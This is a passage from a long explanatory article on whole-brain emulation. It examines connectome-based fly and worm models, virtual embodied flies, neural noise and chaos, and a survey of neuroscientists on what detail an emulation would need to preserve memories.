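Even training did not always produce the right answer. In real flies, one type of T4 cell responds to upward motion. Across the 50 trained versions, this cell type preferred upward motion in some, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The average errors of these three groups on the video task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the reversed versions had an error only about 0.4% higher than the correct ones. In the reversed versions, two types of input cell had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. Selecting the versions with the correct T4 direction was enough to get both input types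 right as well.

The fly's visual circuit can perform the same function in more than one way, just as the crab's stomach circuit can produce the same rhythm with different settings. A model that behaves correctly may therefore have the wrong internal activity, and so not meet the definition of an emulation.

This method also requires researchers to know what a circuit is for. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete sees promise in such models but doubts they will extend easily to a whole brain, because nobody knows what most of its circuits do. Training on a task that all flies perform cannot show what an individual fly has learned.

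### How many neurons researchers would need to record

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how to model a brain when its connections are known but the properties of its individual neurons are not. They simulated two networks with the same connections, a "teacher" that represents the real brain and a "student" that represents the researchers' model of it. The student starts with different values for the properties of its neurons, and training adjusts these values to make it match the teacher.

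A connectome can greatly reduce the number of unknowns in a simulation. Suppose that 1,000 neurons could all connect to one another and that each neuron has two unknown properties. Without a map, the unknowns are about a million possible weights and the 2,000 properties. A map that gives the weights leaves only the 2,000 properties to find.

According to *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a connectome is often not enough to determine a network's activity. A student network can learn to perform a teacher network's task while its neurons behave differently from the teacher's.

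Recording from some of the neurons can resolve this. In a van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), Beiran reported that recording a small subset may be enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's throughout the network. The number required depends on the dimensionality of the activity (how many independent patterns are needed to describe it), not on the size of the network. For example, if the activity of 10,000 neurons is always a mixture of 10 shared patterns, then 10 numbers describe it at any moment. Recording a modest number of neurons can reveal those numbers, and the known connections then constrain the activity of the rest.

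The theory can also identify the most useful neurons to record. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied it to a circuit that controls movement in larvae and another that tracks head direction in adult flies.

This is encouraging for emulation because it suggests that researchers might not need to record every neuron in a brain. But they would still need recordings and a wiring map from the same individual, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe such datasets as exceptionally rare. Researchers can't get these recordings from a preserved brain that wasn't recorded before death.

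The problem would probably also be much harder for a person's memories than these circuits suggest. Head direction is a single angle, so a few patterns of activity can describe it. A lifetime of memories must involve far more independent patterns, most of which would not occur during any one recording session. Researchers who recorded someone reading a newspaper might learn little about the neurons that distinguish one childhood friend from another.

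The theory also assumes that the student has every connection through which the teacher's neurons influence one another. Experiments on worms suggest that an ordinary wiring map misses some of them.

### Why a complete worm map has not led to an accepted emulation

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its wiring in 1986 and have since filled most of the gaps. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that researchers can identify the same neurons in every worm, and that most connections are the same too. Yet the field still doesn't accept any model as an emulation of the worm.

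Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, argues in the McGovern Institute article that this failure shows a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information. But the failure may have other explanations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and note that the field has no standard test for success, which makes it hard for any model to win acceptance. Some worm models already reproduce particular behaviours in a simulated body.

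Direct measurements provide better evidence. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate one neuron at a time in living worms while recording calcium signals from the other neurons in the head. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

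The team then tried to predict these responses from the worm's anatomy. They simulated the network with weights based on the connectome and signs based on gene activity, and let signals travel along every possible route. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured responses. But across all pairs, the predicted sizes fitted the measurements worse than assuming the average response for every pair.

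One possible reason was that the weights and signs were wrong. The neuron AFD, for instance, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate but excites it with a neuropeptide. Randi and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the weights and signs that best matched the measurements, without adding connections absent from the map. The fit improved but remained poor, so even with the best possible weights, this kind of model could not explain the worm's activity from the wiring map.

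Some of the missing signals travelled outside synapses. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and certain other transmitters from one kind of storage packet. The map fitted these worms somewhat better, but still poorly. For example, a neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the anatomical model predicted that activating it would produce no response in three types of neuron. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants.

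The team found 53 pairs in which the second neuron responded in normal worms but not in mutants, which suggests that these pairs communicate entirely outside synapses. That is about 4% of the 1,310 responding pairs, but the share that communicate outside synapses at all is probably higher, because the test misses pairs that also communicate through synapses. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, so they can carry moment-to-moment activity as well as slow changes in mood or alertness.

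For several reasons, these results may not apply directly to larger brains. The worms were immobilised, and their genetic modifications made them much less active than normal. The model's assumptions about timing and voltage may explain part of the poor fit. Neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which is fast in an animal as small as a worm but might be slower or weaker in a mammal's brain.

The fly and worm results also conflict less than they seem to, because the two tests set different standards. Most of the fly predictions were yes-or-no answers about strong pathways to a muscle. The worm predictions had to match the size of the response in thousands of neuron pairs, most of which barely responded. In both animals, the anatomy roughly predicted where strong signals would go. Nobody has yet compared a fly model with measurements as comprehensive as those from the worm.

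Researchers have begun to add the missing signals. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps neuropeptide signalling separately from the worm's synapses. AVD, a neuron type that had been predicted from gene activity to be a hub for such signals, was common among Randi and colleagues' 53 pairs. If neurons of the same type use the same neuropeptides in every animal, an emulation could use neuropeptide data from other individuals.

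A newer model, described in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025), covers only a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement. The researchers activated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the resulting map of responses with the one from living worms. Without stimulation, the model settled into a state that favoured forward movement. Reproducing this group's activity is useful progress, but it leaves most of the worm's nervous system unexplained.

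### Fly models with virtual bodies

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. Andregg (2026) described it in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* as a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy". That number matches the 91% of predictions that held in Shiu and colleagues' study. Those predictions came from a brain model without a body, so their accuracy does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

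Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a more detailed account published two days later, explains how the system works. Shiu is a member of the team, and his model forms the core of the simulated brain. The system repeats four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
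2. The brain model calculates the next 15 milliseconds of activity.
3. The firing of a few chosen output neurons sets the fly's speed and direction, or starts grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers, which learned to imitate the movements of real flies, turn these commands into movements of the legs and body. The movement changes what the fly senses next.

The connectome contributes mainly to the second step, where it helps to determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats. The realistic leg movements come from the trained controllers. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and the system uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its nerve cord. The system also includes Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but Eon Systems calls that activity "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour.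 The company says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd model to show how misleading realistic movement can be. They connected the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs, to the virtual body of a fly. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the body into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The virtual fly walked like a real one.

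Brunton and colleagues explain that only the added network learned, and that randomly connected neurons could have replaced the worm's neurons. Eon's system is less arbitrary, because experiments have linked the output neurons it uses to particular behaviours. But its convincing walk is equally poor evidence that the brain model is accurate. A more informative test would be to shuffle the brain model's connections, leave everything else unchanged, and see which behaviours remain.

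In September 2026, Google Research, the Janelia research campus and their collaborators published a more complete fly map in *Cell*, covering the brain and nerve cord of an adult male. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) counts about 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synaptic connections. Only 40.1% of the connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. The nerve cord carries commands to the muscles, so models based on this map can simulate steps that Eon had to bypass. Another map of the brain and cord, published in *Nature* in June 2026, also traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

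Within days of the male map's release, people were posting videos of fly brains playing *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most do not show a brain model turning what it senses into suitable actions by itself. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained heavily on one song, made little use of what it saw, and could not play other songs. Mineault writes that the connectome is "beside the point" in other projects, which added a flexible trained network on top of it or used training to change its weights.

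### Why a fly's success says little about a person's memories

Shiu and colleagues built their model from one fly's brain and tested its predictions on other flies. This worked because different flies have very similar brains, which means the correct predictions depended on features that flies share. Even males and females have mostly the same types of neuron. According to Nexithon Technologies, a comparison of the new male map with the female one found 8,069 types that match in both sexes, 138 that differ, and 360 that occur in only one sex.

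The other studies also relied on similarities between individuals or cells. Lappalainen and colleagues combined several partial maps and repeated the same wiring across the whole eye. Randi and colleagues averaged the responses of many worms. These are sensible ways to study how a species' nervous system works, but they remove the differences that would distinguish one animal's memories from another's.

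Mineault points out that wiring largely determines what a fly's brain does, whereas learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. A model builder who doesn't know some property of a fly neuron can often use the value from the corresponding neuron in another fly, but could not get one person's learned synaptic weights from another brain this way.

The fly model would leave out many learned changes even if they were visible in the map. If learning doubled the size of a synapse, the model would still give it a strength of 0.275 mV, because it only counts synapses. It could represent a memory stored in the number of synapses between two neurons, but not one stored in synapse size, release probability or ion channels.

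The model also cannot learn. Its weights never change, and a neuron's voltage returns almost completely to rest within about a tenth of a second after activity stops. Andregg acknowledges that the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories. Eon Systems adds that the model largely lacks hunger, arousal and other internal states, which change how a real fly responds to the same taste or smell.

A model that cannot form new memories might still recall old ones. Researchers could test recall by training some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid a different one, then mapping each brain and building a model from it. If each model avoided the smell its fly was trained to avoid, without any information about the training, the maps must have captured the memories. Comparing models based on synapse counts with models that also included synapse sizes would show whether the sizes were necessary.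 If both failed, the cause could be a missing biological property or a poor model of the neurons. Recordings from the same flies before mapping would help to distinguish these causes.

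## Noise and hidden state: why a deterministic model is hard to build

When a brain model disagrees with a recording, its equations may be wrong, it may lack part of the neuron's state, or chance may have changed what the neuron did. These causes are hard to tell apart. Neurons do behave randomly to some extent, chiefly because synapses release transmitter unreliably. Cortical circuits also seem to amplify small differences so quickly that even a perfect copy would stop matching its original within a fraction of a second. A model with random terms can still behave as the original might have, but only if it also includes the stable, slowly changing settings of that particular brain.

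### How missing state looks like chance

In a deterministic model, the rule that updates a neuron's state involves no chance:

next state = f(state, input)

Now suppose that the complete state has a part m, which researchers measure, and a part h, which they don't. The neuron then follows

next m = F(m, h, input)

Two trials can start with the same m and the same input but different values of h, and so end differently, even if F involves no chance at all. No function of m and the input alone can reproduce this, because a function gives only one answer for each set of values. A model based on m can at best give probabilities:

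P(next m | m, input) = Σ P(h | m, input) × P(next m | m, h, input), summed over all values of h

If the neuron is deterministic, the last factor is always 0 or 1, and all the apparent randomness comes from not knowing h.

Consider an imaginary cell with a hidden setting that is equally likely to be high or low. In response to a test input, the cell fires with probability 0.9 if the setting is high and 0.1 if it is low. A model that omits the setting can only predict 0.5. Let Y be 1 if the cell fires and 0 if it does not, and let H be the setting. The law of total variance divides the variance of Y into two parts:

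Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | H]) + E[Var(Y | H)]

where E means the average. The first part measures how far the average response moves with the setting. Both 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.4 away from 0.5, so this part is 0.4² = 0.16. The second part is the variance that remains when the setting is fixed, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in either case. The total is 0.25, exactly the variance of a fair coin toss, and 64% of it comes from the missing setting.

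A single trial cannot reveal this, but repeated trials can if the setting lasts. With either setting, the chance that two successive trials agree (both with a spike or both without) is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Two coin tosses agree only 50% of the time. If the setting has a probability s of flipping between one trial and the next, two trials that are k steps apart agree with probability

0.5 + 0.32 × (1 − 2s)^k

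With s = 0.05, neighbouring trials agree 79% of the time, and trials 20 steps apart only 54%. The decline shows how long the setting lasts. If the cell's setting were drawn at random before every trial, agreement would be 50% and this test could not distinguish the setting from noise.

A second hidden variable might explain some of the remaining variance of 0.09, so that variance isn't necessarily chance either. Showing that a remainder is random requires evidence from the mechanisms inside the cell, because statistics alone cannot prove it.

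Researchers apply the same law to real neurons. *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability* (2025) divides the variance of a neuron's spike count into a part due to changes in its firing rate and a part due to irregular spiking at a given rate. The size of each part depends on how irregular the spiking is. Suppose the expected count in a short period is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so changes in rate contribute a variance of 1. If the variance of the count at a given rate is half its expected value, irregular spiking contributes another 1 on average. The total variance is then 2, the same as the average count. A Poisson process, the standard model of completely irregular spiking, also has a variance equal to its average, so an analyst who assumed Poisson spiking would wrongly conclude that the rate never changed.

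### How repeatable a neuron's spikes are

A direct way to test a neuron for noise is to give it the same input many times. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, did this in slices of rat cortex. They blocked the cells' synaptic receptors with drugs and injected current into the cell body.

When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, the timing of the first spike varied by only 0.6 milliseconds (standard deviation), but that of the last spike varied by 31 milliseconds because small errors in each interval between spikes added up. The researchers then applied a current that fluctuated like the combined input from many synapses, repeating the same fluctuations 20 to 25 times. With this current, every cell could produce nearly all its spikes in clusters that varied by less than a millisecond, although 1 to 2 milliseconds was more typical across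 all the conditions. Occasionally, a spike still appeared, disappeared or moved by tens of milliseconds.

The difference arises because the timing error is roughly the voltage noise divided by the speed at which the voltage crosses the threshold. With noise of 0.1 mV, a voltage that rises by 0.05 mV per millisecond gives a timing error of about 2 milliseconds. If it rises by 1 mV per millisecond, the error is 0.1 milliseconds. Sharp rises in the input also keep errors from accumulating, because they tie the timing of each spike to the input instead of to the previous spike.

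This is encouraging for emulation because it suggests that a deterministic model could convert realistic input current into spikes quite accurately. But precision depends on cell type. *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition* (Russo, Stanley and Najafi, 2025) analysed similar recordings from 1,851 mouse and human neurons, again with their synapses blocked. It measured how often a spike in one repetition occurred within a millisecond of a spike in another. Inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin were more reliable than excitatory neurons, and human neurons were less reliable than mouse neurons.

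Neurons whose membranes responded more slowly were also less reliable (the correlation between membrane time constant and reliability was −0.61). Russo and colleagues suggest that the larger size of human neurons may therefore explain part of the species difference. An emulation of a human brain that used mouse noise levels might make its neurons too reliable. However, most of the neurons received each stimulus only about three times, so the data are better for comparing cell types than for measuring one cell's noise.

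### Channels that open at random

Ion channels are one source of the remaining noise. Each channel switches between open and closed at random as heat jostles its atoms. The voltage changes the probability of switching but does not determine when it happens.

Schneidman, Freedman and Segev (1998), in *Ion Channel Stochasticity May Be Critical in Determining the Reliability and Precision*, tested whether random switching of ion channels could explain Mainen and Sejnowski's results. They simulated a patch of membrane in two ways. The deterministic version used smooth equations for the average fraction of open channels. The random version tracked how many channels were in each state and, every 0.01 milliseconds, sampled from the appropriate probability distribution to determine how many switched.

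A patch of 600 square micrometres had 36,000 sodium channels and 10,800 potassium channels, but only about 50 sodium channels and 300 potassium channels were open when the voltage was near the threshold. The timing of a spike depends on these open channels. The typical fluctuation for 50 open channels is about 1/√50, or 14%, compared with only about 0.5% (1/√36,000) for 36,000 channels.

The deterministic patch fired at exactly the same times in every repetition. The random one behaved much more like the real neurons, with scattered spikes under constant current and a typical precision of 1 to 2 milliseconds under fluctuating current. It also sometimes missed a spike or fired one spontaneously. However, the simulation used equations for a squid's axon and had no dendrites, so it shows only that channel noise could explain the recordings.

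In a model with random channels, the number of channels determines both the average current and the amount of noise. A patch with a few channels that each pass a large current would fire less predictably than a patch with many channels that each pass a small current, even if the average current were the same in both.

### Transmitter release is less reliable still

Mainen and Sejnowski's experiment deliberately excluded synapses, where chance has a larger effect. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites a release probability of about 50% at synapses between one type of large pyramidal neuron in brain slices. It puts the probability at about 10% in living animals, where the fluid around the cells contains less calcium. If each of 100 spikes independently triggers a release or fails to, the number of releases typically varies by 10% of its average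 in slices and by 30% in living animals.

A synapse's average weight doesn't determine how large this noise is. Suppose one synapse releases transmitter on half of spikes and produces a 0.2 mV response when it does, while another releases it on a tenth of spikes and produces 1 mV. Both raise the voltage by an average of 0.1 mV per spike, but the standard deviation from trial to trial is 0.1 mV for the first and 0.3 mV for the second.

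In the synapse model that Nolte and colleagues used, whether a spike triggers transmitter release is a matter of chance, but the probability depends on the synapse's recent history and on a lasting baseline. An emulation needs an accurate baseline for each synapse, but it doesn't need a record of which of yesterday's spikes failed to trigger release. If learning has changed a synapse's baseline, an average for the cell type will not be enough.

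### What one extra spike does

Random events matter more if the rest of the circuit amplifies them. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in living rats, in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the cells it contacts.

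If nothing opposed this growth, one spike would lead to about 22,000 after three steps. Cortical activity does not grow like this after every spike, so inhibition and other effects must cancel most of the increase in total activity, but the pattern of activity can still change. London and colleagues calculated that this sensitivity makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 mV in ways unrelated to any stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates rather than the exact times of spikes.

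Newer experiments have measured how extra spikes affect many cells at once. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used patterned light to make 54 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice fire a few extra spikes, one neuron at a time, while imaging roughly 100 to 300 neighbours of each. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours fired more than before and fewer than 1% fired less. About 2.5% would have appeared more active by chance under the statistical test used, but 15% is still well above earlier estimates that a spike influences fewer than 1% of nearby neurons.

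The response grew slowly with the number of added spikes, by only about a fifth each time that number doubled. Software could also use the other cells' activity to identify which of several neurons the researchers had stimulated, and it was right far more often than chance. The extra spikes therefore briefly left information in the other cells' activity, not just a general disturbance. In *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) found the same slow growth when they stimulated up to 16 neurons together.

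The group explains these results by proposing that the cortex operates near a critical point, where each spike leads to about one more on average, so activity neither dies out nor grows without limit. A simulated network reproduced the slow growth when the researchers tuned it to that point. In *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026) point out that the response grows differently with added spikes than with spontaneous ones, and that nobody yet knows why.

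These experiments can't show how much one spike would eventually change a brain's activity. To find out, researchers would have to return the brain to exactly the same state and run it again without the spike.

### Running the same circuit twice

Nolte and colleagues simulated a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the simulation's complete state at one moment, then resumed it twice with a small difference between the runs. In some versions, they replaced each neuron's input with spikes recorded in an earlier run, so a change in one neuron could not spread to others.

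| Difference between the two runs | Can changes spread? | What happened to the voltages |
|---|---|---|
| Different random numbers | Yes | More than half of full divergence within 20 milliseconds |
| One extra spike in one neuron | Yes | Full divergence, but more slowly |
| A tiny pulse of current in every neuron | Yes | Eventually, similar divergence |
| Different random numbers | No | Rapid divergence, but to a smaller final difference |
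| One extra spike in one neuron | No | A small, brief disturbance |

Once they had fully diverged, the two runs differed as much as runs started from unrelated states. The pulse of current was so weak that most of the spikes it shifted moved by less than 0.05 milliseconds.

In the versions with an extra spike or a tiny pulse, both runs used the same random numbers, so chance did not make them diverge. The circuit was chaotic, meaning its own rules magnified tiny differences. Chaos can make activity look random without any noise, as *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* (2026) also points out. The sensitivity that London and colleagues measured therefore does not by itself show that anything random happens inside neurons.

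When the two runs used different random numbers, they diverged mainly because transmitter release is unreliable. This noise source alone separated the runs about as quickly as all the sources together. Nolte and colleagues estimate that another noise source would have to move the voltage by about 1 mV to speed up the divergence noticeably. However, their model included random ion channels in only 1,137 neurons, so it may understate channel noise.

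Some features of the activity stayed stable as the voltages diverged. The two runs had the same wiring, weights and channels, and most neurons' spike counts varied less than they would in a Poisson process.

Sensory input also made the circuit more predictable. The team fed it spikes that other researchers had recorded in the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex. A small group of neurons then fired at almost the same times in every run, even though the thalamus supplied only 7% of the connections to neurons in the middle layer of the cortex and less in the deeper layers. Most of these neurons became much less reliable when the team stopped the cortical neurons from influencing one another, so the connections that amplified noise also helped spread a reliable response.

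But the activity of the circuit as a whole still differed between runs. During the input, the average correlation between a neuron's voltages in two runs varied between about 0.1 and 0.4, and the effect of a shared starting state faded as quickly as before. If this applies to real brains, an emulation that received the same sights and sounds as the original might reproduce some of the original's most reliable spikes, but it would not reproduce the rest of the activity exactly.

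### Apparent noise that better measurement removes

Experiments on living animals can overstate noise because researchers rarely know everything that affects a neuron. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* (2025) points out that researchers usually average away differences between trials, although these differences are often correlated between neurons. A change in the state of the surrounding network could produce such correlations, whereas independent noise in each cell would not.

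In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) studied mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes occurred within a few milliseconds or tens of milliseconds after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch varied less than in a Poisson process. Anyone who did not know when each touch began could easily have mistaken some of this precise response for noise.

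The variation in spike count was often as small as mathematically possible, but the spikes may still not have been fully predictable. A spike count is a whole number, so a neuron that averages half a spike per touch must have a variance of at least 0.25. A neuron that fires once or not at all, depending on a coin toss, has exactly this variance.

### Three meanings of "not deterministic"

The statement that a brain is not deterministic can be a claim about physics, that the complete physical state of the world does not fix what happens next. Whether this is true matters little for emulation. Even if physics were deterministic, predicting when an ion channel will open would require tracking individual atoms, so any practical model would have to treat the opening as random. A deterministic model can also work well in a random world, at a scale where the randomness averages out.

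A deterministic computer can still simulate noise. Nolte and colleagues generated their random numbers with an ordinary program, which would produce the same sequence if restarted with the same initial number.

The statement can instead mean that neurons are noisy at the level of detail the model uses. The model then needs the form

next state = f(state, input, ξ)

where ξ is a new random number at each step. Nobody can copy the future values of ξ from a brain, and nobody needs to. What the model needs is the right probabilities, including how they change with the cell's state.

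A model may also seem to need randomness only because it leaves out part of the cell's state. Adding random terms cannot fix this if the missing state persists across trials. In the imaginary cell, one setting affects every trial, so a model that draws a new setting for each trial will lose the similarity between them. Builders would have to measure the setting, infer it from the cell's behaviour, or show that they can predict it from something else, such as the cell's type.

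A few trials can be enough to infer the hidden setting. If the two settings are equally likely at first, each spike multiplies the odds in favour of the high setting by nine, so three spikes in three trials make it 729 times as likely as the low setting. But this requires a living brain and an input that produces different responses in the two settings. The crab's stomach neurons kept a trace that only a later challenge revealed, although they fired normally under ordinary conditions.

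### Matching a distribution instead of an exact course

If a brain is noisy, two perfect copies of it would soon differ from each other and from the original, so a model may be correct even if it mispredicts some spikes. A fairer test is to run the model and the brain many times with the same input and compare how often each outcome occurs. A model with random terms can pass this test. A deterministic model gives the same outcome whenever it starts from the same state, so it could pass only if its starting state varied in the right way between runs.

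Matching each neuron's distribution is not enough. Suppose 100 cells like the imaginary one share a single hidden setting, and another neuron fires if at least 60 of them fire. The three models below all have the correct average for every cell.

| Model of the 100 cells | Number that fire | How often the other neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hidden setting, as in the real circuit | About 90 or about 10 | 50% of trials |
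| Each fires independently with probability 0.5 | About 50 | 3% of trials |
| Each always gives an output of 0.5 | Equivalent to 50 | Never |

The second model even gives every cell the correct variance of 0.25. It fails because it has replaced a shared cause with independent chance.

The model therefore has to match the probabilities of whole patterns of activity over time, and researchers cannot check all of these probabilities. If each of 100 neurons either fires or does not, there are about 10^30 possible patterns at a single moment. Researchers have to compare summaries such as firing rates, correlations and behaviour, and a model could match all of these but still fail in an untested situation.

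The model also needs to match the right animal's distribution. Suppose instead that the animal's experience has given each of the 100 cells a lasting setting. A model that drew these settings at random once and then kept them would have realistic firing rates, noise and agreement between trials. It might pass for another animal of the same species, but the wrong cells would be set to high, so it would have the wrong memories if the settings store them. Reproducing this individual would take 100 more bits, one for each cell.

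### Does noise make fine detail unimportant?

One objection is that brains work despite all this noise, so their memories and skills can't depend on details finer than the noise. This argument is strong for quantities that change quickly. In Nolte and colleagues' simulation, the effect of starting from identical voltages was no longer detectable after about 400 milliseconds, which is far too short to support a lasting memory. Spontaneous changes in synapse size also limit how precisely an emulation would need to copy each synapse.

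The argument is much weaker for slow, stable variables. Suppose a neuron's voltage fluctuates with a standard deviation of 3 mV, which is within London and colleagues' range, and its threshold is 1 mV lower than a model assumes. At any one moment, the fluctuations are larger than the error. But if the voltage takes about 20 milliseconds to become independent of its earlier value, 18 seconds contain 900 independent moments, and the average of the fluctuations over those moments is typically only 3/√900 = 0.1 mV from zero. The error is still 1 mV, so the model neuron would fire too rarely for as long as the emulation ran.

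Such an error may be harmless, because other neurons could compensate or the behaviour of interest might not depend on that cell. Researchers could test this by changing one slow variable in a simulation, such as the baseline release probability of certain synapses, and running both versions many times with different random numbers. If both versions recalled the same things equally often, a typical value for that variable would probably be good enough for recall. If their recall differed consistently, the emulation would need the value from the original brain, even if noise hid the difference in any single run.

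## What neuroscientists and emulation researchers think must be copied

Most neuroscientists who answered a 2024 survey think long-term memories are stored mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. They disagree about how much molecular detail is needed to read those memories, and about whether a preserved brain would contain enough information for an emulation. Emulation researchers have responded by planning for several levels of detail and leaving the choice until experiments show which is needed. Molecular detail would take up little storage space compared with images of a brain. Measuring it would be much harder than storing it, although chemical preservation probably keeps most of the molecules that could hold a long-term memory.

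### A survey of 312 neuroscientists

In *What is memory?* (2016), Poo and colleagues described a clear consensus that specific groups of synapses store memories. In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie tested whether that consensus existed. Between August and October 2024, they emailed researchers who had published on engrams or on the electron microscopy of learning and memory, and researchers who had presented at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

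| | Engram researchers | COSYNE researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Replies | 33 (12.1%) | 279 (7.3%) |
| Answered every required question | 25 | 205 |
| Payment for finishing | $75 | $20 |

Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that the brain's structure stores long-term memories "primarily" through lasting changes to its connections and synaptic strengths, rather than through molecular or subcellular details.

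Fewer thought that anyone could read a memory from structure alone. The researchers asked whether it would be possible in theory to read at least one specific, non-trivial memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of an animal's entire brain, including its biomolecules. 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else someone might need to read the memory, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity, 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states, and 15.2% chose chemical and electrical gradients.

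These answers suggest that many participants worried about interpretation. A map might show that learning had strengthened a group of synapses, but a reader could not tell that those synapses stored a memory of a left turn without knowing which neurons respond to left turns.

Participants also said which features would have to be measured to read memories from a brain, from the quantum states of molecules up to cell structures about 500 nanometres across. More than half thought this would require identifying and locating at least some individual biomolecules. This is compatible with the view that synapses store memories, because the number of receptors at a synapse helps to set its strength. But it means that many people who hold that view think a map of the wiring would not be enough.

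Three questions asked for probabilities, on the assumption that preservation had gone perfectly:

| What might be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from a preserved brain | 41% |
| Building an emulation with the original's long-term memory behaviour, from a structural map and recordings of other animals of the species | 40% |
| Building the same emulation with recordings from the original brain's own cells as well | 62% |

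Answers to the question with a median of 41% clustered around 10% and around 75%, so relatively few people gave an answer near the median. The rise from 40% to 62% matters more for emulation, because it suggests that many participants think an individual's cells have properties that researchers could not work out from the structural map and recordings of other animals.

Engram researchers were less optimistic about decoding (median 30%) than COSYNE researchers (50%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants' own estimates correlated strongly (0.76) with their guesses about others' estimates, so it seems many did not realise how divided the field is. Their median dates for the first emulation were 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

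If about 230 people answered the question about synapses, random sampling error would be about 6 percentage points either way. Non-response is a bigger problem, since 92% of the people contacted did not reply. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to take part, but people with strong views about memory may have had one. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not ask separately about skills and about memories of events, which the brain may store differently. Some participants described their answers as "wild speculation".

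The survey is good evidence that experts disagree about what detail an emulation needs, but it cannot show where memories are stored. Abraham and colleagues found no conclusive proof that synapses store them, and the strength of Gallistel's argument that weights store numbers poorly does not depend on how many experts accept it. The word "primarily" in the survey statement also limits what someone building an emulation can learn from the 70.5% agreement. Someone who thinks that synapses hold nine-tenths of a memory and ion channels the rest would agree with the statement, but might expect an emulation without the learned channel settings to fail.

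### Planning for several levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, listed eleven possible levels of detail for an emulation, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. Their roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where an informal poll favoured levels 4 to 6. These run from spiking neurons, through ion channels and voltages, to the concentrations of metabolites and transmitters. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes, even if later ones could leave them out.

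An early emulation might need more detail than a later one because its builders would not yet know what they could safely omit. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest finding out by simulating the same small system at several levels of detail and comparing the results with the most detailed version. If removing a layer of detail makes no difference to memory or behaviour, builders can leave it out of larger models. This works only if the most detailed model is accurate, so that model needs to be checked against living tissue.

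Zanichelli and colleagues set a demanding minimum for calling a model an emulation. In addition to an accurate connectome, it needs:

- neurons divided into compartments
- diverse cell types
- connections that can grow, disappear and change strength
- several interacting systems of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons and synapses respond

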